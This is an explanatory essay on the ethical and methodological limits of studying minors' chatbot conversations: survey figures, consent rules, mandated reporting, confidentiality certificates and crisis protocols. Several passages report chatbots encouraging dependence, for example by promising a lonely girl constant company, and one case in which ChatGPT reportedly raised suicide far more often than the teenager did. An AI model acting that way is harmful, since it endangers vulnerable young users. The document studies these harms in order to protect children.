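# Studying minors' conversations with AI chatbots: ethical and methodological limits

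## What do studies of minors' chatbot conversations try to measure?

Studies of minors' chatbot conversations examine what children and teenagers write to AI chatbots, what the chatbots write back, and whether these exchanges affect the young people's lives. A chatbot is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language. A minor is anyone under 18, although laws often treat children under 13 differently from those aged 13 to 17. The studies use conversation logs, which are stored records of what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other, with times and account details. The companies that run the chatbots hold most of these logs, and outside researchers see few of them.

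### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports the newest nationally representative figures for the United States, from a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by the non-profit Common Sense Media. The survey found that 65% had used AI chatbots in their free time. Among teenagers, 77% had done so, as had nearly half of those aged 9 to 12, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. In Europe, EU Kids Online (2026), a network of academic researchers, found that about two-thirds of children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries regularly used AI tools. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, put use among those aged 8 to 17 at 56% in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026).

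NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) includes a higher figure, 90%, from a survey of 5,500 students by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity. Those students attended 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity, according to the Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. They may differ from other American students, and the error this would cause is called selection bias.

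Most minors use chatbots for schoolwork, information and fun. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in the Pew Research Center report *How Teens Use and View AI* that 57% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot to search for information and 54% had used one to get help with schoolwork. Sixteen percent had used one for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Estimates of how many young people turn to chatbots for emotional support vary between surveys. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 people aged 9 to 17, 37% of those who used AI had discussed "feelings or personal problems" with it, or about 32% of the whole sample. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The surveys covered different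 ages and months, but much of the gap probably comes from the wording. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a teacher has discussed a feeling but may not think of it as seeking emotional support.

Chatbots come in two main kinds. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on almost any subject. Companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, give the chatbot a persona, and users talk to it as a friend, partner or fictional character. Assistants have far more young users. In Pew figures that Ben's Bites relayed in *A survey of 1,458 US teens*, 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI.

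Common Sense Media reported in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had used "AI companions". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* explains that the definition included general tools such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them for company. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey, notes that its introduction told respondents to leave out homework helpers. The 72% is therefore the share of teenagers who had used any chatbot for company, and we can infer little from it about how many had a companion app. Products also change. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, so older logs from its teenage users come from a service the company no longer offers them.

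### From a message to a harm

In an invented case, a 14-year-old girl asks a general-purpose chatbot to help her balance a chemical equation at 9.40 on a Tuesday evening. Twenty minutes later, between two questions, she writes that once again nobody sat with her at lunch, and adds "lol". The chatbot replies that this sounds hard and that it is always there for her. She writes two more messages about lunch, goes back to the homework and closes the app at 10.35.

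Exposure means a minor's contact with risky content or behaviour in a conversation, whether or not harm follows. A researcher reading a conversation has to judge whether the messages amount to exposure. If a chatbot promises a girl constant company, one reader might see an invitation to depend on it, and another might see ordinary kindness. Harm is a worse outcome in the minor's life, such as injury, distress or lost sleep. After the conversation, the girl might begin to avoid her classmates and talk to the chatbot instead, or she might equally feel better and go to bed.

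The distinction predates chatbots, and Livingstone (2013) explained it in *Online risk, harm and vulnerability* by comparing online risk to road accidents. The risk to a child on the road is the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. Officials can estimate both because they know how many children are hurt and how badly. Researchers on internet safety had no equivalent figures for harm online. They instead calculated the share of children online who had encountered pornography or bullying there, which is like reporting how many children cross the road. Livingstone called this share "the risk of the risk".

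Livingstone complained that surveys seldom established exactly what a child had seen. Chat logs record this word for word, but they don't show which children were harmed.

Four questions arise along the way from message to harm: how common something is, how severe, for whom, and caused by what.

Prevalence is how common something is, measured as the share of a stated group in which it occurs. The group may consist of users, days or conversations, and the choice can change the result greatly. Suppose the girl mentions loneliness in each of 30 conversations in a month, while 29 classmates have one conversation each, all about homework. Loneliness then comes up for 3% of users but in 51% of conversations.

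Published figures don't always make clear which group they describe. *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots*, a Florida Atlantic University press release on a survey of 3,466 teenagers, describes the 47.1% who reported a bad experience with a chatbot as "nearly half of users" in one place and as a share of all teenagers surveyed in another. If the figure refers only to users, it amounts to 28% of all teenagers surveyed, since 60.2% had tried a chatbot. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* then describes the same answers as "exposure" to harm, which conflates reporting a bad experience with being exposed to harm.

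Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose that analysts define the people or conversations at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the period before they start counting. Their worked example covers conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event is a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year.

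Even this careful question does not measure harm as defined here, because the event it counts is something a chatbot does. Mengesha and colleagues call that event harm, and use "exposure" for the amount of opportunity, such as the number of relevant conversations. Of the 12 matching entries they found for 2025 in a public database, six described individual people, three were composites covering many people, and three reported safety tests, in which there was no vulnerable user to hurt. The estimated total ranged from 10,014 to 110,025 events, compared with two in 2024, but this is not evidence of a five-thousandfold rise in injured people.

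How serious a message is depends on the child as well as the words. Two girls could send the same message about lunch, one after a bad week and the other after months of depression. In *The 4Cs*, a classification of online risks to children, Livingstone et al. (2021) note that protective and vulnerability factors, in the individual and in society, affect whether risk leads to harm. An average over all minors can therefore look reassuring even when a small group is doing badly.

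Cause is the hardest of the four to measure. Suppose 1,000 lonely 14-year-olds use a chatbot, and it presents itself to 100 of them as a substitute for friends. By the end of term, 20 of those 100 see less of their classmates. The prevalence of exposure is 10%, and 20% of the exposed later have a worse outcome. If 20% of the other 900 also see less of their classmates, there is no sign that the replies made a difference. If only 5% do, the replies might account for 15 of the 20 cases, unless the children who received them were worse off to begin with.

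Surveys can rarely establish whether chatbot use affects mental health or the other way around. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that students who used AI when in distress reported poorer mental health, but that she could not tell from her data which came first. The psychologist Anne Maheux suspects that each affects the other.

### What a log contains and what it omits

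The company's log of the Tuesday conversation would contain what both sides wrote, the time of each message and the account that sent it. A researcher could see from the log that homework took up most of the hour, that the remark about lunch came at ten at night, and that the chatbot's reply invited her to say more. Logs from the following weeks would show whether she raised the subject again.

A child's real age may be missing from the data because she entered a false date of birth, or none. Common Sense Media points out that ChatGPT works without an account. Someone else may also be doing the typing. Among AI users aged 9 to 12 in the same survey, 37% used AI on a shared family device and 47% on a school computer or tablet.

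The log also doesn't show her mood, since "lol" might mark a joke, embarrassment or real misery. It doesn't show the rest of her evening either; perhaps her sister came in at 10.36 and they talked until midnight. She may also have told the story to a character on a companion app, or to the chatbot inside Snapchat, which the first company's log would not record. If she never mentions lunch again, the log will look the same whether she made a friend, lost interest in the chatbot or took her troubles to another one.

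Some of what a log contains may still go uncounted. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies and researchers use classifiers, programs that sort text or accounts into categories such as "mentions self-harm". Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, read the category definitions in 17 safety schemes and child-safety tests. Of the 144 categories they could place with confidence, 104 described the chatbot's output, 25 the user's intentions, and 15 the user's own condition or the effect on the user.

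None of the categories in the published definitions that Egal and Taskin studied covered a child's report that another person was hurting her. Companies may have other categories that they keep private. Egal and Taskin give the example of a girl who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Researchers who count only dangerous replies would miss this conversation if the chatbot explained volcanoes and ignored what she said about her arm.

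### Who may hold a copy

The company that runs the chatbot has the most complete record of the conversations, including both sides of each one and the account's history over time, but it only has data from its own product.

Users can often get a copy of their chat logs too, and may give it to researchers, which is called data donation. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used 253 Character.AI logs donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21. Some logs took up to 40 minutes to read, so the researchers showed parents and experts short extracts with links to the full text. Because the donors chose to take part and there were only 11 of them, they cannot represent teenagers in general.

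A parent may hold a partial copy through a monitoring app on the child's phone. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) used data from one such app, which recorded what children typed through a special keyboard but not the chatbots' replies. The app missed anything typed on another keyboard, relied on the parent for the child's age, and could not detect whether somebody else was using the device. In the invented case, such an app would record the remark about lunch but not the promise of constant company, which would matter most to a study of chatbot behaviour. Without an app, many parents have little idea that a conversation exists. McClain and colleagues found that about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

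Courts are the fourth holder of these conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT, and his family's lawsuit made parts of his conversations public. According to the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that advised the family's lawyers, the filings show that he began with homework in late 2024 and came to treat the chatbot as a confidant. They also describe the chatbot as mentioning suicide six times as often as he did. Such records can reveal changes over months that a single conversation could not. But one side in the dispute selected these excerpts, and the case became public because it ended in a death. The excerpts cannot be used to estimate how many other teenagers moved from homework to confidences without coming to harm.

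### Useful detail and intrusive detail

The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for wider access to logs, says researchers would need more than single transcripts. They would need to follow the same anonymised user across many sessions, know how features such as the chatbot's memory shaped the replies, and link the conversations to facts about the person, such as demographics, health scores or measures of loneliness. These additions would fill many of the gaps in the Tuesday log, but each would make the girl easier to recognise.

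De-identification, the removal of details that show whose record it is, offers only limited protection. A program can delete a girl's name and school, but a classmate might still recognize her from the lunch table, the chemistry class and the quarrel she mentions a week later. A researcher who deletes those details as well has little left to study. Egal and Taskin describe the same difficulty in child protection, where nobody can notice a child's passing mention of abuse without inspecting what children say in private.

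The Center considers it riskier to leave the data solely with the companies than to share it under safeguards, but it gives no measurement of either risk. Children have reason to be wary of both arrangements. Only 30% of children in the EU Kids Online survey trusted companies to protect their privacy.

How much a study must intrude on children's privacy depends on its question. Counting the conversations that mention loneliness requires knowing almost nothing about any one child. To find out whether a chatbot made a child lonelier, a researcher would need months of the child's messages and some information about their friendships, and those messages would mention many classmates who never agreed to be in a study.

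## Who can consent to the study of a minor's conversations?

In the United States, a parent or guardian usually has to agree before a minor can take part in research (parental permission), and then the minor has to agree too (assent).

The rules appear in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the online edition of Title 45, Part 46 of the federal regulations. The general part, the Common Rule, covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Subpart D adds protections for children in research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports. It dates from 1983, and HHS's *Final Rule Amending Subparts B, C, and D* (2024) amended it without changing its substance. Many universities apply the same rules to all their research, whoever pays for it.

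### How an ethics board decides

Suppose a university researcher wants to read a conversation in which a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that nobody sat with her at lunch. The rules protect her if she is a "human subject", which she is if the researcher interacts with her, or studies private information and can readily tell from it who she is. Private information includes anything a person provides for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view. Most conversations with chatbots are private in this sense.

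An ethics board must judge the risk of any study that isn't exempt. Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. The definition doesn't specify whose daily life. A girl with a violent stepfather faces serious risks every day, but that would be a perverse reason to let researchers expose her to more risk.

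If the board finds the risk minimal, it can accept one parent's permission together with the child's assent. One parent can also be enough for a riskier study that may benefit the child directly. If a riskier study offers her no such benefit, both parents must normally agree. The risk may then be only slightly above minimal, and the study must be likely to yield vital knowledge about her disorder or condition. Any other study needs the approval of the health secretary, who must consult experts and the public.

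Reading old chat logs rarely benefits the children who wrote them, and ordinary problems such as eating lunch alone are not disorders. A study of ordinary teenagers' logs can therefore usually go ahead only if the review board considers reading private messages a minimal risk. That risk depends largely on how well the researchers protect the data, since the most likely harm is that someone who knows the teenager will see what they wrote.

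Assent means the child actively agrees; a failure to object doesn't count. The board considers the children's ages, maturity and psychological state when deciding whether they can give it.

A board can also grant a waiver of consent, which may cover both parental permission and assent. It must find that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
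- if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the work without it;
- the waiver will not harm the rights and welfare of the people studied;
- the researchers will give those people further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

### When de-identified records fall outside the rules

De-identification can make consent unnecessary. If the company removes a minor's name and account details, and the researcher cannot readily work out who the minor is, the minor is no longer a human subject under the Common Rule. A researcher who does see identifiable records can still qualify for an exemption by recording only information that doesn't identify the minor, and by not contacting the minor or trying to re-identify them. This exemption applies to children as well as adults.

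A record counts as identifiable only if the investigator can readily identify the girl from it. A record can therefore count as non-identifiable even if her classmates, the people most able to embarrass her, would recognise her in it. Federal agencies must reconsider the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with advice from specialists in re-identification.

The Common Rule's exemption for surveys and interviews covers many studies of adults but almost none of children. A researcher needs a review board's approval and, as a rule, a parent's permission to ask a minor five questions about chatbots, but may need neither to read six months of the minor's de-identified messages. This imbalance could grow, because HHS is considering a revision of the Common Rule that would expand some exemptions.

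### What a British teenager can decide alone

English law gives teenagers more say. For drug trials, a parent must consent on behalf of anyone under 16. No statute sets an age for most other research, and ethics committees often borrow a principle from medical law. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), a case about contraceptive advice, the House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she fully understands what it involves. By analogy, a 15-year-old who understands a low-risk study could agree to it herself. But the case was not about research, and many committees and schools still want a parent's agreement for anyone under 16.

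British teenagers aged 16 or 17 can usually consent on their own to a study of their chatbot conversations. American rules define children as people too young, under local law, to consent to the treatments or procedures in the research. A study of chat logs involves no treatment, so review boards generally go by the age of majority, which is 18 in most states. In those states, a 17-year-old would normally need a parent's signature as well as their own.

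### When asking a parent gives a secret away

A teenager may have told a chatbot something because he didn't want his parents to know. If researchers recruit gay teenagers for a study of chatbot use, the permission form alone could reveal a boy's sexuality to his father. A form for a more general study reveals less, but it may still lead a parent to ask what the conversations contain.

Some parents might well expect to see what a researcher sees of their child's conversations. In the interviews for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, parents objected to chatbots that promoted values at odds with the family's beliefs about sexual identity, sexual behaviour and politics, and they wanted notifications about sensitive topics such as sex, drugs and bullying. The developmental psychology experts in the same study preferred to alert parents only in a crisis. The main study included only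 eight parents, however, and they were discussing safety features rather than research.

Researchers often recruit teenagers through their parents. *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of privacy settings on social media, recruited 11 teenagers aged 14 to 17 by contacting parents, most of them through a registry. The parents answered the screening questions and enrolled their children. To help teenagers speak freely in interviews for *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study on a similar subject, researchers asked whether parents were present. One parent chose to stay in the room. A parent's presence might make a teenager guarded about Instagram settings, and it would matter far more if the researcher were asking about self-harm.

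Subpart D partly addresses this problem. A board may waive parental permission where it is "not a reasonable requirement to protect the subjects", such as for neglected or abused children, but the researchers must provide another form of protection. This waiver is meant for studies designed around particular conditions or groups, and a researcher who collects chats from ordinary teenagers doesn't know in advance which of them have violent parents. A board might reasonably refuse to apply the waiver to every teenager in a general sample.

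An independent adult could sometimes stand in for the parent. For some of the riskier studies, Subpart D already requires each child in state care to have an advocate who has no other ties to the researchers or the guardian organisation. Someone in a similar role could explain a chat-log study to a 16-year-old and check that she understood it.

### Should older teenagers decide alone?

The wording of the waiver of parental permission supports letting older teenagers consent for themselves. It treats permission as a way to protect the child, so there is little reason to require it when it puts the child in danger. Older teenagers can also understand a simple study of their messages, and the privacy at stake is theirs. Many of them already share the same messages with a technology company without asking anyone.

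A teenager who exports her whole chatbot account for a study can't easily weigh what she is giving away, because months of conversation contain more than anyone remembers. A parent might think to ask how long the researchers will keep the files and who else will read them. The teenagers whose conversations matter most to a study of harm may be depressed or frightened when the researcher approaches them, and some will find it hard to refuse an adult. If taking part upsets them, their parents will usually have to look after them.

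These objections are strongest against a study that copies a teenager's entire account on the basis of one signature. Most of them are weaker if a 16- or 17-year-old can review each conversation before sharing it and consult an independent adult. For a 13-year-old, parental permission remains the better default unless there is a particular reason to think that asking for it would endanger her.

### Two consent procedures

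In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sought agreement from both parents and teenagers. They were building a classifier to detect risky conversations, and collected 344 real conversations from 11 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and four young adults, recruited through local high schools and online. They first explained the study to a parent or guardian on Zoom and obtained spoken permission, which was confirmed by email. They wrote to the teenager only after that, asking for assent in age-appropriate language.

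A researcher then met each teenager alone on Zoom and reminded her that she could withdraw without penalty. The researcher helped her export her chat history from services such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, and the teenager chose which parts to share. Afterwards the team used software to remove identifying details and checked the results by hand.

A parent could therefore prevent a teenager from taking part, but the teenager chose which conversations to share. A girl could leave out everything she had said about home, and the omitted conversations may be the ones a study of harm most needs.

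Maheux and colleagues studied 3,363 young people whose parents had installed the Aura monitoring app. When they registered, the parents accepted terms stating that de-identified, aggregated information might be used for research. The researchers obtained the messages through an optional keyboard on the children's devices. The WCG Institutional Review Board approved a waiver of consent, and the paper describes no procedure for obtaining the children's assent. Six of the nine authors worked for Aura.

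To protect the children, the researchers also worked with de-identified records, grouped the few users under 10 together, and made up the quotations in the paper so that nobody could search for a child's real words. They used OpenAI's models to sort the messages, under an agreement that OpenAI would not retain the data.

The Aura study had 3,363 users, hundreds of times more than the YouthSafe study, and included messages that a teenager might never have chosen to show a researcher. This is a scientific advantage, but it also makes the lack of assent troubling. Children had typed sexual role-play and accounts of their distress, and nothing in the published procedure indicates that they knew researchers would study these messages.

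### Do terms of service count as informed consent?

Accepting an app's terms falls well short of informed consent as American rules define it. Researchers must begin with a short account of the main reasons for and against taking part. They must explain the study's purpose, duration, procedures and foreseeable risks, and name someone who can answer questions. They must also make clear that people can refuse without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to, whereas a parent who rejects an app's terms normally can't use the app. Terms of service also commonly limit the company's liability, but a research consent form must not release anyone from liability for negligence.

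A looser form, called broad consent, covers future studies that nobody has yet planned. Even this requires describing the kinds of research, the kinds of institution that might carry it out, and how long they may keep the data, so a line about possible research use is not enough. In any case, the parents accepted Aura's terms, but assent has to come from the child.

Maheux and colleagues don't present the terms as informed consent, so they needed the board's decision. They call that decision both a "waiver of consent" and an "exemption determination", but under the Common Rule, only a waiver requires the board to find that the study could not practicably go ahead if the researchers asked for consent.

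Asking parents and children for permission seems to have been practicable. The determination dates from July 2024, months before the children typed the messages, between January and September 2025. The parents were current customers and Aura had software on every child's device, so it could have sent a notice to both parents and children. The case would be different for an archive of old conversations whose authors had closed their accounts and changed their email addresses.

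A better argument for the waiver is that asking for consent would have changed the results. Some families would have declined, and a child who knew that researchers might read her messages could have switched to another keyboard. Maheux and colleagues note that their approach reduced self-selection. A board could reasonably accept this as a reason not to ask beforehand, but it doesn't justify leaving families uninformed after the data are collected. From the published description, the exemption seems a firmer legal basis than the waiver, though it doesn't settle whether the children deserved to be told.

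The rules also give companies an awkward incentive not to ask for broad consent. If a person has refused broad consent for the use of her identifiable records, a board cannot later waive consent for that use, whereas a waiver remains possible if the company never asked her.

### Withdrawal and payment

Under the American rules, researchers must tell people who consent to a study that they can stop at any time without penalty. In the Aura study, users could turn the keyboard off whenever they liked, which Maheux and colleagues describe as maximising agency and privacy. This gave users some control over future messages, but a child who doesn't know about a study can't decide to leave it, and turning off the keyboard doesn't remove what she has already typed.

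Even a well-informed teenager can't always withdraw everything she contributed to a study. Yu and colleagues used the donated conversations to train their classifier. If a participant changed her mind a year later, the team could delete her file, but the classifier would still reflect her messages unless they retrained it without them. If the records had been de-identified so that researchers could no longer tell which were hers, they couldn't delete those either. An honest assent form would give the date after which participants can no longer withdraw their data.

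Donated conversations may also reach readers the donor did not expect. The teenagers whose Character.AI logs appear in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* had donated them for research, with parental permission and their own assent. The parents interviewed for that study could open the full logs. A 15-year-old who expected a university researcher to read her role-play may not have expected someone else's father to read it too.

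Yu and colleagues gave each participant a $15 gift card on completing the session. The American rules set no limit on payment, but researchers must minimise the possibility of undue influence. Few adults would share a painful secret for $15, though the money may mean more to a 13-year-old with no income. A flat payment for the session is safer than a payment for each conversation, which would reward teenagers for revealing more. Participants who stop halfway should still receive the full amount, so that they don't lose money by withdrawing.

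### Friends and relatives in the conversation

The girl's log also contains information about her classmates. Under the Common Rule, a person is a human subject if a researcher obtains identifiable private information about them, even if someone else wrote it. If the girl names a friend and describes the friend's eating disorder, the friend may be a subject too.

Asking the friend's parents for permission could reveal the disorder to them, so it would probably do more harm than deleting her name. Researchers also couldn't sensibly ask a mother's boyfriend for permission to read a child's statement that he hits her. In such cases they can remove the identifying details or ask the board for a waiver.

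Removing people is easier when they write their own messages. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils at a summer camp chatted in a group and tried to spot which participants were AI. If a pupil had not given assent or had no parental permission, the researchers replaced the text of that pupil's messages with a tag, which kept the order of the conversation intact. In a chatbot log, the girl mentions the friend in her own messages, so a researcher can't hide the friend without removing part of what the girl wrote.

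In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), interviewers reminded the 24 parents to keep to their own experiences and leave out private or sensitive information. Researchers who study stored chat logs can't give such a reminder, because the conversations have already taken place.

### Which rules bind a company?

A company that studies its own users with its own money generally falls outside these federal research rules, unless a federal agency regulates the work, as may happen with medical products. Some of what companies do also isn't research under the Common Rule, which covers only investigations designed to contribute to general knowledge. A chatbot company could test two styles of reply on lonely 14-year-olds to see which kept them talking longer, and these rules would not require it to consult an ethics board. A university team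 that ran the same experiment with an HHS grant would need a board's approval and, unless the board waived them, parental permission and the teenagers' assent. Privacy and consumer protection laws do apply to the company, but they address different issues.

Companies can voluntarily submit their studies to ethical review. Maheux and colleagues reported no financial support for their study but still submitted it to a review board, as journals and universities commonly expect. Companies usually have to seek review only when they work with an academic partner or plan to publish, so the studies they keep private are the least likely to receive outside review.

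The Common Rule does not count surveillance by public health authorities as research, and it specifically includes tracking increases in injuries from consumer products. A state health department that had legal authority to collect reports of self-harm linked to chatbots could therefore do so without meeting the Common Rule's consent requirements.

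## What should researchers do when a conversation shows a child in danger?

Researchers who read minors' private messages will sometimes come across a child who wants to die or who describes an adult hitting her. Their ability to help depends largely on whether they designed the study to keep a link between the messages and the child.

### Keeping or cutting the link

If a research team keeps a child's name and telephone number, a clinician can call the child. But a thief or a careless research assistant could also use those details to link the child to everything in the log. Destroying the details removes that risk, but then no one can call. Researchers who rely on the Common Rule's exemption for records without identifying details have already given up the option of contacting the child.

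*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.4 million Instagram messages from 80 teenagers with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour, without any researcher reading them. Software removed names and other identifying details, and AI models processed the text inside a secure system. These steps also protected the teenagers' friends and other contacts, who had written more than two-thirds of the messages. The teenagers came from paediatric practices that had screened them for depression and suicide risk, so they had a possible route to help that didn't depend on the researchers, which a team recruiting strangers online can't count on.

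If people are going to read the messages, the team can store names separately so that readers see only a participant number. A clinician who takes no part in the analysis keeps the list that matches numbers to names. The list is still a risk, so the team should set a date for destroying it and tell participants the date.

### One message, read an hour later or eight months later

Suppose a researcher opens a newly uploaded log at ten at night and reads that a 15-year-old boy told a chatbot at nine that he intends to kill himself. The researcher calls the clinician on duty, who looks up the boy's number and phones him. The clinician asks whether he wants to die, whether he intends to act, and whether he has a plan and the means to carry it out.

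Those questions follow the advice of a panel of scientists, clinicians, lawyers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts, reported in *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020). The panel also agreed that a team should contact a parent if a high-risk teenager doesn't respond. The clinician shouldn't assume that the chatbot company has already alerted the boy's parents, because such alerts have failed in product tests.

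The panel said teams should respond to an imminent risk within 12 hours of learning about it, at most. That limit allows for teams with nobody on duty overnight, but it is far too long for a boy who may act tonight. The experts split evenly on whether to ask the police to check on someone at high risk. Some considered this a last resort because police visits can turn violent, especially for people from ethnic minorities. But if neither the boy nor his parents answer, the police may be the only people who can reach him in time.

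If researchers can't trace a log to the child, they could ask the company that supplied it to find the account. If the child donated the log anonymously, the researchers can't do anything.

Now suppose he sent the same message eight months ago, so it is weak evidence of how he is tonight. If he exported the log last week, he was alive then, and the clinician can read what he has written since the message. He may have recovered, or got worse and stopped mentioning it. Sending the police would be hard to justify, and ringing his parents could expose a secret for no benefit. But past suicidal thoughts are a warning sign, and perhaps nobody else ever knew about his. The clinician should ring him within a few days, ask how he is and offer help, and involve his parents only if he seems to be in danger now.

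Researchers should respond more urgently to an old message about abuse than to one about suicide. If a girl wrote eight months ago that her mother's boyfriend hits her, he may still be living in the house.

### Who has to report abuse

Every American state requires some people to report suspected child abuse or neglect, usually to a child protection agency or the police. Nearly all put this duty on teachers, doctors, social workers and therapists. Some, including Texas and New Jersey, put it on everyone. The reporter needs a reasonable suspicion rather than proof, and failing to report is usually a crime.

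Under these rules, a university researcher's duty to report can depend on the state and the researcher's profession. California's list includes university employees who have regular contact with children, but they must report only abuse that happens on the university's premises or in its programmes. A computer scientist there who reads about the mother's boyfriend might have no legal duty to report him, while a psychologist on the same team might have one. In Texas, both would have to report him. When the child lives in a different state from the researcher, the team needs legal advice on both states' laws before it collects any data.

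These laws mainly cover harm that other people do to a child. They don't usually apply when a child says he wants to die, so a research team's duty to help him comes mostly from professional ethics and from what the team promised its ethics board.

For *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes*, Tanni, Akter and colleagues (2024) collected Instagram messages from 173 people aged 13 to 21. Their consent form stated that they were mandated reporters of child abuse and would act if a minor was in impending danger. A team in any state can promise to act, whether or not the law requires it to report, although a Certificate of Confidentiality complicates this.

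### What a Certificate of Confidentiality protects

A Certificate of Confidentiality is a federal protection against demands for identifiable, sensitive research data. Wolf, Ram and colleagues (2024), in *Certificates of confidentiality*, explain that its holder must refuse subpoenas and warrants for such data, and that courts may not admit the data as evidence without the consent of the person concerned. The protection covers all copies of the data and never expires. Under *NOT-OD-17-109* (2017), a policy notice from the National Institutes of Health, research that the agency funds receives a certificate automatically if it collects this kind of data. Other researchers can apply for one.

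The certificate covers only material created or compiled for research, so a litigant who can't get a girl's conversation from a university could still demand the original from the chatbot company.

Courts have seldom tested certificates. In the best-known case, *People v Newman*, a court upheld a doctor's refusal to give police photographs of patients at a methadone clinic. But Wolf and colleagues describe a juvenile court case in which researchers had to give Connecticut's child welfare department identifiable data about four abused or neglected children, even though the department already had custody of them. University lawyers often rely on other arguments in court because they fear a ruling that would weaken certificates for everyone.

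A certificate doesn't prevent reports that the law requires, such as reports of child abuse, according to the hospital system Mass General Brigham's guidance, *Certificates of Confidentiality* (2023). The difficulty is with reports that a researcher wants to make but has no legal duty to make. In 2016 Congress removed the wording that had allowed voluntary disclosures. The U.S. Code now bars disclosure to "any other person not connected with the research", which appears to include a suicidal boy's mother. A California computer scientist who voluntarily reported the mother's boyfriend could be breaking the terms of her certificate.

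Researchers can solve most of this problem by getting consent, because the law permits disclosures the person has agreed to. Teachers College, Columbia University's *suggested consent form language describing coc protections* has a space for researchers to list what they will report despite the certificate, such as child abuse or harm to self or others. In a study of minors, the parent and the teenager should both agree to that list, including calls to parents and emergency services, before the teenager shares anything.

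### Sexual images of minors

Chatbot logs can contain photographs that users upload and images that the chatbot generates. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess sexually explicit images of anyone under 18, with no exemption for research. The ban covers pictures that teenagers take of themselves and computer-generated images that look like photographs of real children. It does not cover written sexual role-play, though obscenity law may still apply.

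Someone with fewer than three child sexual abuse images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement, without keeping copies or letting anyone else see them. Online service providers must report these images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they become aware of them. A university team isn't normally a provider, but state law may require it to report.

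Tanni and colleagues told participants not to share nude images of minors and to delete any before uploading their data. They also told participants that the team would have to report any it received. These instructions protect the researchers, but they could lead a girl to delete evidence against an adult who is blackmailing her. The instructions should therefore tell her how to report him before she deletes anything.

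Instructions alone are a weak safeguard when archives are large, because few teenagers would check every picture. *Unfiltered* (2025), for example, used data from an Instagram project that collected over seven million messages from 195 young people's accounts. A safer method is to remove all image files on the participant's own device and upload only the text. Ding and colleagues took a similar approach in their analysis, using only the time and type of each non-text message.

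### A workable protocol

Researchers first need to find the messages that need attention. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) used a list of words and phrases to search 2.14 million pieces of text that 208 teenagers had typed on their phones over six months. The list flagged 8,247 pieces. Staff judged 53% of these to be about suicide, and an estimated 14.5% of that group expressed the writer's own serious, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Others were jokes, song titles or worries about friends. If all 208 teenagers had taken part at once, staff would have had about 45 alerts a day to check, perhaps three or four of them serious.

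Bloom and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, which raised more false alarms than the word list. Newer models may do much better, and a chatbot log gives them more context because it includes the replies. But the clinicians in the study found it hard to tell a real intention from a bid for attention without knowing more about the teenager.

*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) examined the messages of five teenagers who had gone into hospital in a suicidal crisis during the study. Nobody had monitored participants' text for suicidal language as they typed it. In four of the five, suicide-related language and negative sentiment both increased in the ten days beforehand. One girl's suicide-related language rose elevenfold the day before. Live monitoring might have given some warning, but both signals also rose at times when no crisis followed.

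A team that collects messages live needs a clinician on call, including at night, since Bloom and colleagues found that suicidal language was most frequent between midnight and 6 a.m. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, high survey scores sent an automatic alert to the researchers, who contacted the participant within 15 minutes and then the parents if there was no reply, but reviews ran only from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. *SIMON*, another study of suicidal thoughts, did not use live monitoring, partly because experts disagree on how to judge current risk and partly because phones uploaded data only over Wi-Fi. Participants received helpline details instead.

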